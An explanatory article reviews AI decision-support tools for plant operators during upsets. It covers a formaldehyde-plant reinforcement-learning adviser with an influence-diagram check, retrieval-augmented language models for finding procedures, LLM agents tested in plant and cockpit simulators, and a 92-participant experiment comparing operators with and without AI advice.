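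Abbas and colleagues also tested an agent outside its training range. They trained it on a 65 per cent disturbance to one of the plant's feeds, then tested it at 70 per cent. The agent could not bring the flow back to normal on its own, but a conventional controller working alongside it compensated for the shortfall. The formaldehyde adviser has no such backup when the tank's automatic control has failed, so it needs another safeguard against a bad number from the agent.

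### Checking the value

As that defence, the adviser compares the agent's value with the interval that the influence diagram recommends. If the value lies inside the interval, the operator sees the exact value. If it lies outside, the adviser discards it. *Dynamic Influence Diagram-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework and Application for Decision Support* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2023) explains that the operator then sees only the interval and the adviser's shortened version of the procedure. For the controller failure, the agent suggests 5.6 m³/h, which passes because the interval runs from 4 to 7.

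This check catches the failure that people most fear from a neural network, a wild answer in an unfamiliar situation. If the agent suggested 12 m³/h, the operator would not see it. The designers gave the influence diagram authority over the agent because an engineer can inspect the diagram's equations and tables, while the agent is a black box.

The check is loose, though, because the interval is 3 m³/h wide, ten times the width of the written range of 5.2 to 5.5. A suggestion of 4.1 would pass, although it is barely above the normal flow and well below the written range. The adviser could also compare the agent's value with the written range, but the designers don't describe such a step.

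A more serious gap is that the check doesn't test the diagnosis. For example, a pipe that both nitrogen supplies share might be blocked, and the model might not include that fault. The adviser would attribute the low flow to the valve control and recommend a higher setting. When that failed, it would attribute the low flow to the main supply and recommend the backup, which can't get through the pipe either. Every number might still lie inside its interval, because both are based on the same wrong diagnosis. A faulty sensor can distort both in the same way.

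An adviser could handle this better by checking whether any fault in its model makes the conflict measure negative. If none does, it could tell the operator that the readings don't fit any modelled fault and that the written procedure is the safer guide. The published algorithm doesn't include this check. Even if it did, the check would miss the blocked pipe, because a listed fault seems to explain the readings.

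The operator sees the suspected fault, its possible consequences and the recommended actions. Amazu and colleagues added a button for accepting a suggestion, which is purple while the suggestion is pending and white afterwards. Gertman and colleagues recommend that operators of computerised procedures be able to call up the logic or calculations behind a step. These are a reading and a limit for a Type 2 procedure, but for this adviser they would be probability tables, costs and a neural network, which an operator could hardly examine during an upset. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest a "what if" display that predicts the result of following the advice. This would be easier to use, but the prediction would come from the same model as the advice.

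### Rules and simulations

Other designers avoid probabilities and costs by turning the procedure itself into rules. *Concept of an intelligent operator support system for initial emergency responses* (Kang and Lee, 2022) describes one such system for the first steps of a nuclear emergency. It compares all the relevant readings with their limits at once, whereas a crew works through them in order. It then selects the tasks using the procedure's "if, then, else" logic. For instance, it tells operators to stop the reactor coolant pumps if at least one safety injection pump is running and pressurizer pressure is below 97 kg/cm².

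An engineer can trace that recommendation to a line in the approved document, a considerable advantage over the formaldehyde adviser. There are also no costs to argue about and no agent to check. However, a rule treats a reading just above the limit quite differently from one just below it, even when the instrument isn't accurate enough to tell them apart. Mietkiewicz and colleagues criticise rule-based systems for handling uncertainty poorly. Rules copied from a procedure also have the same gaps as the procedure. Kang and Lee limited their rule-based system to the early steps, partly because these are simpler than the later ones, and even there they rely on a neural network to diagnose the accident.

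A plant simulation can cover more faults than designers could work out by hand. Sandia National Laboratories' *Dynamic, risk informed decision support systems and methods* describes a Bayesian network built with methods that include dynamic event trees. These trees follow an accident forward in time and branch wherever a piece of equipment might work or fail. Analysts usually generate the branches by running a simulation. The network can then link a pattern of readings to the accident sequences that could have produced it, but it will miss anything the simulation leaves out, such as the shared pipe if nobody modelled it.

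Some newer designs include checks that the formaldehyde adviser lacks. In *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, Cho and Lee (2026) present a display for a learned diagnosis system that includes a test of whether the sensor signals are reliable. It shows the leading diagnosis and, on request, the alternatives with a confidence level for each. It also predicts how long the crew has before a trip and checks whether the diagnosis is consistent with the entry conditions of the written abnormal procedure. This consistency check compares the AI's answer with something outside its model, which the interval check doesn't do. Cho and Lee have not yet tested the display with operators.

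## Can language models find, explain and write procedures reliably?

The formaldehyde adviser calculates from plant readings. A language model, an AI system trained on text to answer questions and write in ordinary language, can work from the plant's documents instead. An operator could ask it why the tank pressure is falling and what the procedure requires.

A language model might find the approved text and display it unchanged, explain it in new words, or draft a procedure where none exists. Engineers have already reviewed the approved text, but nobody has reviewed an explanation the model has just written.

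### From a question to an answer

A plant's procedures are usually private, so they are seldom in a language model's training data and the software has to supply them with each question. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation. *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (Rossi, Mariani and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical system, built for the Italian shipbuilder Fincantieri. The ship system in the study has more than 100 manuals, each with hundreds of procedures.

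The software first cuts the documents into passages. Rossi and colleagues tried lengths of 400, 800 and 1,000 characters, so a passage might hold only a few steps. Another model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. When the operator types a question, the software makes an embedding of that too and compares it with the passages by cosine similarity:

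cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

q is the question's list of numbers and p is the passage's. The top line multiplies the numbers in the same positions and adds the products, and the bottom line corrects for the size of the numbers. A result closer to 1 means a better match.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this invented example uses two. Suppose the question's embedding is (3, 4), the current PAL01 procedure's is (4, 3) and a superseded revision's is (5, 12). The current procedure scores 24/25, or 0.96, and the old one scores 63/65, or about 0.97. The software ranks the old one first because the formula doesn't include which revision is in force.

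The software then gives the language model the question and the best few passages (four in the Fincantieri system). The model writes its answer a piece at a time, each piece a probable continuation of everything before it. The passages make their wording more probable in the answer, but the model doesn't have to copy them. The operator sees the answer with references to the passages.

### How a PAL01 answer can go wrong

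Suppose the operator types "PAL01 is on and nitrogen flow is 3.1, what do I do?" The answer should be to switch the nitrogen valve to manual, set the flow between 5.2 and 5.5 Nm³/h and watch the pressure for two minutes.

If engineers have changed that range, the library may still hold the old revision, which is almost identical to the new one. Filters can help, and *Integration of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge Access* (2026), a design for the ELBE particle accelerator, combines the similarity search with filters for subsystem and date. But filters rely on the plant's records. At Texas City, managers certified an outdated procedure as current every year, so a filter would have accepted it.

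Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SOPRAG*, point out that splitting a document often separates a step from the equipment and conditions it applies to. For example, a plant with two similar methanol tanks would have two similar procedures, perhaps with different flows, and a passage that starts at "set the flow" may not name its tank. Local terminology also makes searching the documents harder. *Practical Application of Large Language Models in the Nuclear Power Generation Industry*, a thesis on documents from Canadian-designed CANDU reactors, describes site-specific jargon and acronyms with several meanings.

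The answer may also omit a condition, such as the 0.5 kW minimum for the methanol pump. If a passage ends just before that limit, the search may not return the next passage, which contains it. A language model can also leave out a condition it received, especially when the operator wants a short answer.

The order of steps matters too. If an operator sets the flow before switching the valve to manual, the automatic controller may change it back. The search ranks passages by similarity, so the model may receive step 8 before step 3 and have to work out the sequence.

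Finally, the model may invent a set point. After the words "set the flow to", the most probable continuation is a number, whether or not the retrieved passages contain one. Software could catch many invented numbers by rejecting any that don't appear in the cited passages, but it would miss a number that the passages give for a different tank.

Displaying the whole approved procedure, rather than having the model rewrite it, avoids missing conditions, reordered steps and invented numbers, but the model still has to find the right procedure for the operator.

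### Finding the approved text

A language model that searches procedures by meaning is more useful when the operator has only a symptom to describe. An operator who knows the alarm tag doesn't need one, since clicking on the tag opens the procedure.

Rossi and colleagues tested this with 25 sets of symptoms chosen at random from the Fincantieri manuals. When a question used the manual's terms, the search ranked the right passage first 34 per cent of the time and included it in the top four 41 per cent of the time. With more generic synonyms, those figures fell to 10 and 19 per cent. The manuals contain many similar procedures, so a small change of wording was enough to bring up the wrong one.

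Lin and colleagues assembled 800 procedures from data centres, liquid cooling, building management and airline services, and had a language model write 1,000 questions about them. Standard keyword and embedding searches ranked the right procedure first for 28 to 67 per cent of questions, depending on the field.

They then built a search that keeps track of which procedure each step belongs to. It compares the question with each procedure's title and a one-line summary, then with maps of the equipment, causes and order of steps. The search ranked the right procedure first for 40 to 64 per cent of questions and put it in the top five for 64 to 93 per cent. The right procedure came first for only 46 per cent of questions on the liquid-cooling collection, although it had 53 procedures, fewer than the formaldehyde plant's 80.

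Given these results, a search should show the operator several titles to choose from instead of opening the top one. A small plant might partly avoid the problem, because many current language models can read hundreds of pages at once. The software could supply all 80 alarm procedures with every question, without splitting them. The model would then receive every condition, though it could still confuse two similar tanks.

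### Explaining the text in new words

Rossi and colleagues also read the answers from the best of their three language models, Qwen 7B, and compared them with the manuals. They asked about each set of symptoms in four ways:

| How the question was worded | All steps | Some steps | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual's terms, with the manual named | 64% | 28% | 8% |
| Generic terms, with the manual named | 48% | 16% | 36% |
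| Manual's terms, no manual named | 44% | 20% | 36% |
| Generic terms, no manual named | 24% | 20% | 56% |

Each row covers 25 questions, so the 8 per cent figure represents only two wrong answers. Of the 16 complete answers in the top row, seven also contained extra steps. These may have been harmless, but an operator would have to decide whether they were. No Fincantieri staff took part in the assessment.

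For questions in the manual's terms, the model gave complete answers more often than the search found the right passage. When the search missed it, the model could sometimes work out a complete answer from similar procedures and general knowledge. Even with no documents, it gave every step for 28 per cent of the best-worded questions. Some of the manual's remedies are easy to guess, such as replacing a faulty touch screen. But if the model guesses, the passages listed under its answer don't support it, so an operator who checks them can't tell whether the guess is right.

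Qwen took about 12 seconds to answer, which is fast enough even in the seven minutes before the tank's low-pressure switch operates, but checking the sources would take longer.

The results also depend on who judges the answers. Rossi and colleagues had three other language models score a much larger set of answers for similarity to the manual, and vaguer questions did little to lower those scores. But when the researchers read the answers themselves, they found that the share of wrong ones rose from 8 to 56 per cent as the questions became vaguer.

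Lin and colleagues' results had a similar mismatch. GPT-4o gave their data-centre answers a perfect average score for quality, although their search had ranked the right procedure first for only 40 per cent of those questions. GPT-4o scored the answers on whether the steps were clear, precise and concise, which can also be true of an answer from the wrong procedure. An error rate judged only by a language model therefore deserves little weight.

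Both teams used models well behind the best of 2026. Fincantieri's manuals are confidential, so Rossi and colleagues chose small models that could run on computers the company controlled. Lin and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to generate answers. A current leading model would very likely do better with the same passages, but it would still need the search to find the right ones.

### Drafting a procedure that doesn't exist

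Rossi and colleagues removed the remedies from the manuals but left the symptoms, to test whether a language model could fill the gap. Qwen then answered 52 per cent of the best-worded questions wrongly, and 72 per cent of the vaguest. An automatic comparison of wording had suggested a loss of less than 10 per cent.

An operator in the middle of an upset could hardly use answers like these, but an engineer drafting a procedure months ahead has time to correct them. *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance* includes a drafting experiment in which an AI agent, without extra training, had to write a new procedure that paralleled an existing manual.

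Imitating a manual's form is easier than writing a sound procedure, though, because a sound procedure also depends on hazard analysis. A language model could have written tidy steps for emptying the Toledo refinery's fuel gas drum, but without that analysis a reviewer would have had nothing to check them against. The draft might still have been useful if it had prompted someone to do the analysis.

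A language model's output is easier to check when the model converts something that engineers have already approved. *Structured Digitization of Nuclear Power Plant Operating Procedures Using Large Language Models*, by Kim, Ulrich and colleagues, is about turning existing nuclear procedures into structured digital form. A Type 2 computerised procedure needs a similar form before it can compare a step's limit with a live reading. An engineer can check the conversion line by line against the original, and no language model has to run during the upset.

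Language models can also help with the paperwork around a change. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications* (Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues, 2025) uses them to interpret the operating limits in a nuclear plant's licence and to draft requests to amend it.

Some of the best drafting results come from control logic, the instructions that automatic controllers follow. In *Spec2Control*, Koziolek, Braun and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn written requirements into control diagrams. Across 65 test cases, it produced 98.6 per cent of the correct connections without help. The researchers, who report that the method saves 94 to 96 per cent of human labour, work for ABB, which makes control systems and is adding the method to its engineering tools.

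A small error rate adds up over a whole diagram. If each connection had a 98.6 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, a diagram with 50 connections would be completely correct only about half the time (0.986^50 ≈ 0.49). A wrong connection looks much like a right one, so the reviewer has to check them all. Engineers can also run control logic on a simulator before installing it, and they could test a drafted procedure the same way if the simulator covers the upset.

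### Language models at the controls of a simulator

In other simulator tests, the language model chooses the actions itself. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) connected language models to a simulated acetone plant. Software detected a fault, ranked the likely causes and retrieved facts about the equipment. The model then chose up to three commands, such as starting a spare pump or changing a set point. It could not bypass the automatic trips.

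The test covered 20 scenarios with one, two or three faults. With no AI agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. When the software carried out any valid command from the agent, the plant stopped in seven scenarios with GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B, and in 13 with the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Starting the spare pump was enough to recover from most single pump failures, and a plant could automate that step without a language model.

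The researchers then tried several ways of checking each command before it was carried out. One was a fixed set of rules covering the agent's evidence, its authority and the plant's operating procedures. These rules often rejected proposals because the agent's record left out procedure steps, put them in the wrong order or cited evidence that wasn't in the plant data. With this check, stops fell from 13 to seven for Llama and from seven to five for GPT-5 nano, but rose from seven to eight for Qwen. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops may be due to chance.

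Asking the same language model to review its own proposal was less useful. Llama's stops rose from 13 to 15. *ADMITBench* (2026), a related framework for testing industrial AI advice, acknowledges that a rule check's verdict can be misleading if the plant's procedures are incomplete or its encoded limits are wrong.

A command that looks reasonable can do harm. In one case, a drum at the top of the distillation column was leaking, and an unchecked GPT-5 nano agent lowered the drum's level set point. The controls then drew out more liquid, and the plant tripped at about 23 minutes instead of 46. In another test, on six difficult cases, adding an operating manual and more information about the process did not reliably help. GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini both kept proposing to pump more liquid out of a drum that was already draining.

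The simulation also paused while the agent generated each decision. The slowest combination of model and check averaged 405 seconds per decision, nearly all of the seven minutes available after the PAL01 alarm. GPT-5 nano with the rule check was much more practical, averaging 28 seconds.

OperAItor tests recovery from faults, but its agents don't work through an emergency procedure from start to finish. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an aviation test, comes closer to that and uses newer models. It gave 12 language models three attempts at each of 73 emergency tasks in simulated cockpits of two light aircraft. The simulator automatically checked every attempt against rules taken from the aircraft's handbook.

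The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6 per cent of attempts, and the weakest in 12.3 per cent. In two-thirds of all failures, the model achieved the critical result, such as restarting an engine, but missed some other required setting. Models also left out steps they had carried out in another attempt at the same task. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded on all three attempts in only 53.4 per cent of tasks, so a plant that tested it only once on each upset would overestimate how consistently it succeeds.

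Yuan and colleagues did not give the models the handbook's emergency text, so these figures reflect the models' general knowledge. The models might omit far fewer steps if given the text. Some of their mistakes came from reasoning that was plausible in general but conflicted with the handbook for that aircraft. A language model advising on one of two similar methanol tanks could make the same kind of mistake.

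Neither test included the strongest models available in December 2026. OperAItor used small models, so its results are little evidence of what the strongest ones could do, and even the aviation results may already be out of date.

### What companies and laboratories offer

Vendors are already selling language-model and agent products to process plants, or preparing to. ControlRooms, a Texas company, launched a troubleshooting system with four AI agents for chemical and energy plants in September 2026. According to its press release, *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* (Chemical Online), the system learns how thousands of measurements normally vary together and detects departures from that pattern before conventional alarms sound. The idea resembles the formaldehyde adviser's conflict measure, but the claim of earlier detection is the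 vendor's own.

Honeywell made a bolder claim in June 2026, when it introduced Experion Cognition for Borouge International, a plastics producer, and described the product's purpose as autonomous control-room operations (*Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations*, Hydrocarbon Processing, 2026). This is the vendor's description of what the product will deliver, not a measurement of how well it works.

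Argonne National Laboratory in the United States gives the language model a much smaller job, which is to explain to the operator faults that another tool has identified. That tool, PRO-AID, diagnoses faults from plant data and physics-based models. Another program sets out the reasoning in a fixed structure and limits what the language model can write. The laboratory's press release, quoted in Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, says this eliminates hallucinations, meaning statements that the language model makes up. Even if it does, the operator would still get a wrong explanation if PRO-AID identified the wrong fault.

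## Do operators perform better with AI advice than with procedures alone?

In the formaldehyde experiment, some participants had an AI adviser and others faced the same upsets without it, so the results can show whether operators do better with its advice, which a test of the AI system alone can't. Those with the adviser acted sooner and restored the tank pressure faster in the two simpler upsets. But there was no sign that they failed less often, and in the hardest upset, which included an alarm flood, the adviser made no clear difference to the outcome.

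### How the experiment worked

Ninety-two volunteers took part, 36 women and 56 men, with an average age of 25. Most were master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino. The rest included PhD candidates and some professors. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23 and gave each group one more kind of support than the group before it:

| Group | Procedures | Alarm priority colours | AI adviser |
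|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paper | No | No |
| 2 | Paper | Yes | No |
| 3 | On screen | Yes | No |
| 4 | On screen | Yes | Yes |

The difference between groups 3 and 4 is therefore the effect of the adviser. No group had the adviser without the procedures, so the experiment can show what advice adds to procedures but not what would happen if advice replaced them.

Amazu and colleagues trained participants only briefly, with a five-minute video and then 30 to 45 minutes on the process, the operating procedures and their own group's tools. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and a watch that recorded pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance. Each worked through three upsets of 15 to 18 minutes, always in the same order: the failed pressure controller, the failed nitrogen supply, and the failed cooling-water control with its alarm flood. Participants had the most practice when they reached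 the last and hardest upset, but they were probably also the most tired. Because every group followed the same order, this doesn't bias the comparison between groups, but it makes it harder to say how much of the drop in performance came from the upset itself.

The simulator logged each participant's actions. Reaction time ran from the start of the fault until the participant switched the relevant control to manual. Recovery time, which applied only to the tank upsets, ran until the PAL01 alarm cleared. Response time ended with the last adjustment of the nitrogen flow in the first upset and with the switch to the backup supply in the second. A tank run counted as a failure if the plant shut down or the pressure was still not recovering at the end. A cooling-water run counted as a failure if the reactor set off its highest temperature alarm.

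### Faster action, but no fewer failures

Amazu and colleagues' 2025 analysis used data from 87 of the 92 participants, including 21 each from groups 3 and 4. The table compares the group that had the adviser with the group that had only on-screen procedures. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the adviser had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

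| Measure | Controller failure | Supply failure | Cooling failure with alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | No difference (p = 1) | No difference (p = 1) | Not significant (p = 0.18) |
| Consequences for the plant | No difference (p = 1) | Better with adviser (p = 0.004) | Not significant (p = 0.28) |
| Reaction time | Faster with adviser (p < 0.001) | Faster with adviser (p < 0.001) | Not significant (p = 0.15) |
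| Recovery time | Faster with adviser (p < 0.001) | Faster with adviser (p < 0.001) | Not applicable |
| Response time | Not significant (p = 0.08) | Faster with adviser (p < 0.001) | See below (p = 0.06) |
| Accuracy of the setting | Not significant (p = 0.20) | Better with adviser (p = 0.001) | Not significant (p = 0.63) |
| Number of alarms | Fewer with adviser (p < 0.001) | Fewer with adviser (p = 0.008) | Not significant (p = 0.39) |

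Almost everyone in every group handled the first upset successfully, so the experiment had little room to show a reduction in failures. The second upset is more informative because the two groups failed about equally often, but the consequences for the plant were less severe in the group with the adviser. The improvement was therefore probably among the milder outcomes, such as air getting into the tank, which is still dangerous.

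Amazu and colleagues made 34 comparisons between these two groups and found 15 significant differences, when chance alone would probably have produced one or two. A strict correction for the number of comparisons lowers the significance threshold to about 0.0015 (0.05 divided by 34). The faster reaction and recovery times easily meet this threshold, but the better consequences in the second upset do not. The evidence that the adviser saved time is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it made the plant safer. How much time it saved is less clear, because the published tables give p-values but not average times.

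The researchers also graded each participant's "overall performance", and the group with the adviser did better in both tank upsets. The grade was based only on recovery time, so it is not separate evidence of good plant handling. The fastest quarter of participants were graded "optimal", the next quarter "good" and everyone else "poor", so about half would have been "poor" even if everyone had saved the tank with minutes to spare.

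The accuracy result also needs some care. The researchers measured accuracy as an error, comparing each setting with the middle of the written range. In the first upset the middle is 5.35, so a participant who followed the adviser's 5.6 exactly would lose a little accuracy. In the second upset, the setting measured is the power of the methanol pump. The researchers also replaced six missing accuracy values with zeros, which count as perfect scores on this measure.

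The failure results also don't rule out that the adviser affected safety. With 21 people in each group, even a real drop in failures from 65 to 45 per cent would usually go undetected.

### Early warning or good advice?

Abbas and colleagues explain that the adviser could identify a fault before any alarm sounded. Participants without it had to notice the falling readings themselves or wait for the alarm. Some of the time saved may have come from the earlier warning rather than the recommendation. A plant could get part of that benefit by setting an ordinary low nitrogen flow alarm to go off earlier, although this would also produce more false alarms.

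In the supply failure, the recommendation probably helped too. A participant who trusted it could skip most of the two-minute watch that the written procedure called for before switching to the backup, and the group with the adviser switched sooner. To separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the early warning, researchers would need another group that received only the warning.

The experiment also favoured the adviser. Its designers had built and trained it for these upsets, and Abbas and colleagues treated its suggested settings as the ideal response when scoring how well people followed them. The results therefore show the effect of correct advice, not the average effect of an adviser that is sometimes wrong, which would be lower and might even be negative.

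### Why the advice helped less in the alarm flood

The result for the third upset is the most disappointing, because alarm floods are one of the main reasons for wanting an adviser. The only significant difference was that participants with the adviser acknowledged more alarms, which is weak evidence of how well they controlled the reactor.

The response time in this upset measures how long the participant kept working before the temperature spiked, up to a maximum of 1,080 seconds, so a longer time is better. The group with the adviser had shorter times. The difference falls just short of significance (p = 0.06), although the paper's summary table marks it as significant. This is weak evidence against the adviser.

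The advice may have been too hard to follow. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, the journal version of their preprint, plotted the cooling-water settings that the adviser's reinforcement-learning agent recommended. The recommended value kept rising and falling, so following it meant making constant and sometimes abrupt changes while alarms continued to arrive, which is easy for software but not for a person. During the alarm flood, the group with the adviser became less accurate and reported a heavier workload.

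Abbas and colleagues suggest either letting the system make the changes itself or leaving the operator to handle the upset manually when the advice becomes impractical to follow. They also say that a better agent would take human delay into account. This could be a less drastic solution than automation. An agent penalized for each change during training might learn to recommend one steady setting that an operator could enter and leave alone, even if it controlled the temperature a little less precisely.

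The cooling-water fault itself also limited how much the agent could help, because only a field operator could repair it. A correct diagnosis was therefore less useful than in the tank upsets.

Colouring the alarms by priority, a much simpler change than adding AI, seemed to help most in the flood. Group 2, which had paper procedures and priority colours, failed less often than group 1, which had paper procedures and plain white alarms (p = 0.034). Group 2 also kept the reactor under control for longer (p = 0.002). Its longer response times are an advantage in this upset by Amazu and colleagues' own definition, although the researchers describe them as if they were a drawback. Neither p-value would pass a strict correction for the number of comparisons, so this finding needs repeating. Still, the experiment offers better evidence for colouring the alarms than for adding AI to prevent failures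 in a flood.

### Two sets of success rates

Amazu and colleagues also give a probability of success for each group in each upset, and these figures are easy to mistake for the share of participants who succeeded. They are estimates from two statistical models. For the alarm flood, the models disagree:

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 (adviser) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
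| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

Paper procedures with coloured alarms appear best in the first row, with the adviser third, but the adviser is first in the second row. The results probably differ because the logistic regression has a single coefficient for "group". It appears to treat the group as a number from 1 to 4, so its estimates tend to rise or fall steadily from one group to the next. It would therefore be unlikely to show that group 2 did best, even if that were true. The Bayesian network can represent such a pattern, but it has data from only about 20 people per group.

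Amazu and colleagues use the first row to conclude that paper procedures with prioritised alarms worked best in the hardest upset. The direct comparisons of failures only partly support this. They show a difference between groups 1 and 2, but none between groups 2 and 3 (p = 0.56) or groups 3 and 4.

The researchers also used the Bayesian network to calculate how much each piece of information reduced the uncertainty about whether a run would fail. The number of alarms scored 0.26, the choice of upset 0.20, and the participant's group only 0.01. The score for alarms doesn't mean that they cause failure, because a run that is going badly sets off more of them. But the low score for group suggests that the kind of support mattered far less to failure than the choice of upset.

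### Paper against screen

Groups 2 and 3 had the same coloured alarms, and their procedures were written in the same format. Group 2 had the procedures in a booklet with a table of contents and yellow tabs, so the comparison tests the medium more than the wording.

Whether participants read the procedures on screen or on paper made little difference. In the first upset, the screen group made their final nitrogen adjustment sooner (p = 0.029). In the second, more of the screen group had "good" recovery times and fewer had "poor" ones, while the paper group had more people at both extremes (p = 0.045). In the alarm flood, the screen group acknowledged fewer alarms (p = 0.005). Neither failures nor consequences differed significantly in any upset. Three significant results in about 30 comparisons is only slightly more than the one or two expected by chance.

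Amazu and colleagues report more alarms in the first upset for the group with on-screen procedures, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.058). They also suggest that on-screen procedures may reduce the number of alarms, which this result does not support.

The design of a procedure may still matter. Amazu and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Xu and others, in which two ways of presenting emergency procedures led to different error rates. Moving the same steps from paper to a screen is a smaller change than rewriting or rearranging them. The on-screen procedures here also didn't show live readings inside the steps, a feature that might save operators the most work.

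### Workload and situation awareness

An operator can act quickly without understanding what the plant is doing. Abbas and colleagues therefore also measured situation awareness, which means knowing what the plant is doing, why, and what it will do next. They compared groups 3 and 4 on situation awareness, workload, and the signals from the watch and glasses.

Their papers contain several inconsistencies. Both versions report 47 participants but divide them into groups of 23 and 25, which makes 48. The preprint's results section reports better overall performance without the adviser, while its discussion reports better performance with it. The journal version reports better performance with the adviser in both sections, and the 2025 analysis agrees, so the sentence in the preprint's results section was probably a mistake.

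The contradiction about situation awareness remains in the journal version. The results and discussion say that awareness was lower in the group with the adviser, but the abstract and conclusion say that it increased. The results section is more reliable because it describes the actual scores. Mietkiewicz and colleagues also report a trade-off between performance and awareness, which supports the results section, but their finding comes from the same experiment and is not independent confirmation.

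It is harder to say what the lower scores mean. One of the two measures, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), is a questionnaire that participants filled in after each upset. It combines three ratings:

SART = U − (D − S)

U is how well the participant felt they understood the situation, D is how demanding it was, and S is how much attention they gave it, including their alertness and concentration. Suppose a participant without the adviser has U = 15, D = 12 and S = 20, for a score of 23. Another participant, with the adviser, understands the situation equally well but finds it easier and doesn't have to concentrate as hard, with U = 15, D = 10 and S = 14, for a score of 19. A lower SART score can therefore mean that the adviser made the task less absorbing, even though the participant understood just as much. Abbas and colleagues also print the formula differently, as demand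 minus attention. If they used that version, a lower score would not indicate lower awareness.

For the other measure, a researcher asked questions aloud during the upset, usually at about the sixth, eighth and twelfth minutes, and scored the answers from 1 to 5. This is a more direct test, but the two groups got different questions. In the tank upsets, participants without the adviser had to say which alarm to check first and why PAL01 had sounded. Participants with the adviser had to say what the AI's suggestion was about and whether it was clear what to do and why. Someone could answer this second set well by reading the suggestion box, or badly despite understanding the tank, so the scores can't fairly be compared across the two groups.

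Among participants who had the adviser, those who followed its suggestions more closely also had higher awareness scores. Abbas and colleagues take this as a sign that using the advice and understanding the plant can go together. But this more hopeful finding has the same problem, because if the questions were about the suggestions, the people who paid most attention to them would naturally do well.

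Awareness does seem to be connected with success. When Amazu and colleagues added the questionnaires to their 2025 model, low SART scores and high workload scores both strongly predicted failure. However, participants filled in these questionnaires after the upset, when many of them would have known how it had gone. Participants who knew they had failed were unlikely to report a good understanding of the situation.

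The group with the adviser reported lower workload and task complexity on average across the three upsets, despite the increase in workload during the alarm flood. This comparison comes from a chart of group averages, with no p-value for the difference. The watch data are inconclusive. Participants with the adviser had a lower pulse, which suggests less stress, but higher skin conductance, which usually suggests more. The journal paper's conclusion mentions only the pulse.

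In the experiment, people with the adviser probably felt less burdened during the simpler upsets. There is reason to be concerned that they were also less aware of the tank's state, but the experiment doesn't establish this. A better test would ask both groups the same questions about the tank, such as how the pressure will change in the next two minutes.

### What participants used and what they thought of it

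Participants with the adviser still used the procedures. According to the logs, they opened significantly fewer than the group without it during the controller failure, but the difference was not significant in the two harder upsets. They seem to have found the adviser's short instructions sufficient for the simple problem and gone back to the written procedures for the harder ones. They may not have read every procedure they opened. In the eye-tracking data, they looked more at the adviser's suggestions than at the procedures during the critical alarms.

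Abbas and colleagues looked more closely at six people from this group, chosen for their different ways of using the tools. Four relied mainly on the adviser, and three of these also paid attention to the exact values it recommended. One relied on the written procedures and one used both. Because the six were chosen for variety, their choices can't be used to estimate how many of the whole group preferred the procedures.

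The participant who relied on the procedures was slower, set off more alarms and failed, but gave the adviser a higher trust rating than the comparison participant did, who had followed its advice. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the first participant felt in hindsight that the advice would have led to a better result. If so, a trust rating collected at the end of an experiment is a poor guide to whether people will use an adviser when they need it.

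Participants also rated how well the procedures had supported them. The papers give the scale as both 1 to 5 and 1 to 7, but the scores fit a five-point scale better:

| Group | Controller failure | Supply failure | Cooling failure with alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: paper, plain alarms | 4.14 | 4.05 | 3.62 |
| 2: paper, coloured alarms | 4.33 | 4.57 | 3.48 |
| 3: screen, coloured alarms | 4.23 | 4.15 | 3.32 |
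| 4: screen, coloured alarms, adviser | 4.26 | 3.98 | 3.10 |

The only significant differences were in the supply failure, where group 2 rated its procedures higher than groups 1 and 4 did. Groups 1 and 2 both had paper procedures, so the procedures alone cannot explain the difference between them. Coloured alarms may have made it easier to find the right page. In the same failure, the group with the adviser recovered the tank faster than the group with on-screen procedures alone, but rated its procedures lowest. Perhaps people who had short instructions beside the full text simply found the full text less useful.

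### Finding the right procedure in a nuclear plant

Hsieh and colleagues tested a system in 2012 that was narrower in scope than the formaldehyde adviser and only helped people find the right abnormal procedure. Thirty-two graduate students used it after training and a qualification test. According to a summary by Abbas and colleagues, the system cut both errors and decision time by 25 per cent and raised decision accuracy by 18 per cent. The students also reported less mental workload and preferred having the system.

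These results are encouraging because operators made fewer errors as well as faster decisions. However, the percentages are hard to judge without a baseline, since a 25 per cent cut could mean going from four errors to three or from 40 to 30. The experiment also ended once operators had chosen a procedure, so it doesn't show whether the plant would have ended up in a better state. It did not measure situation awareness either, as Mietkiewicz and colleagues point out.

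The two experiments suggest that support can be most useful when the operator struggles to work out what is wrong or which document applies. The nuclear test consisted entirely of that task. In the formaldehyde tank, a quick diagnosis let participants skip steps and save time. In the alarm flood, the hard part was carrying out a long series of adjustments, and knowing the cause did little to make them easier.

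Both experiments relied mainly on students, who may gain more from advice than working operators would. Experienced operators already know how to respond to many alarms, so advice on a familiar fault might save them little time. On a rare fault, they might benefit as much as students and be better able to spot a bad recommendation. The formaldehyde data provide only limited and mixed evidence on how experience matters. Among the six participants whom Abbas and colleagues studied closely, the one most familiar with the industry preferred the procedures and the one least familiar preferred the adviser. But across the group, people who knew more about control rooms tended to rate the adviser as more helpful and to use its suggestions more.

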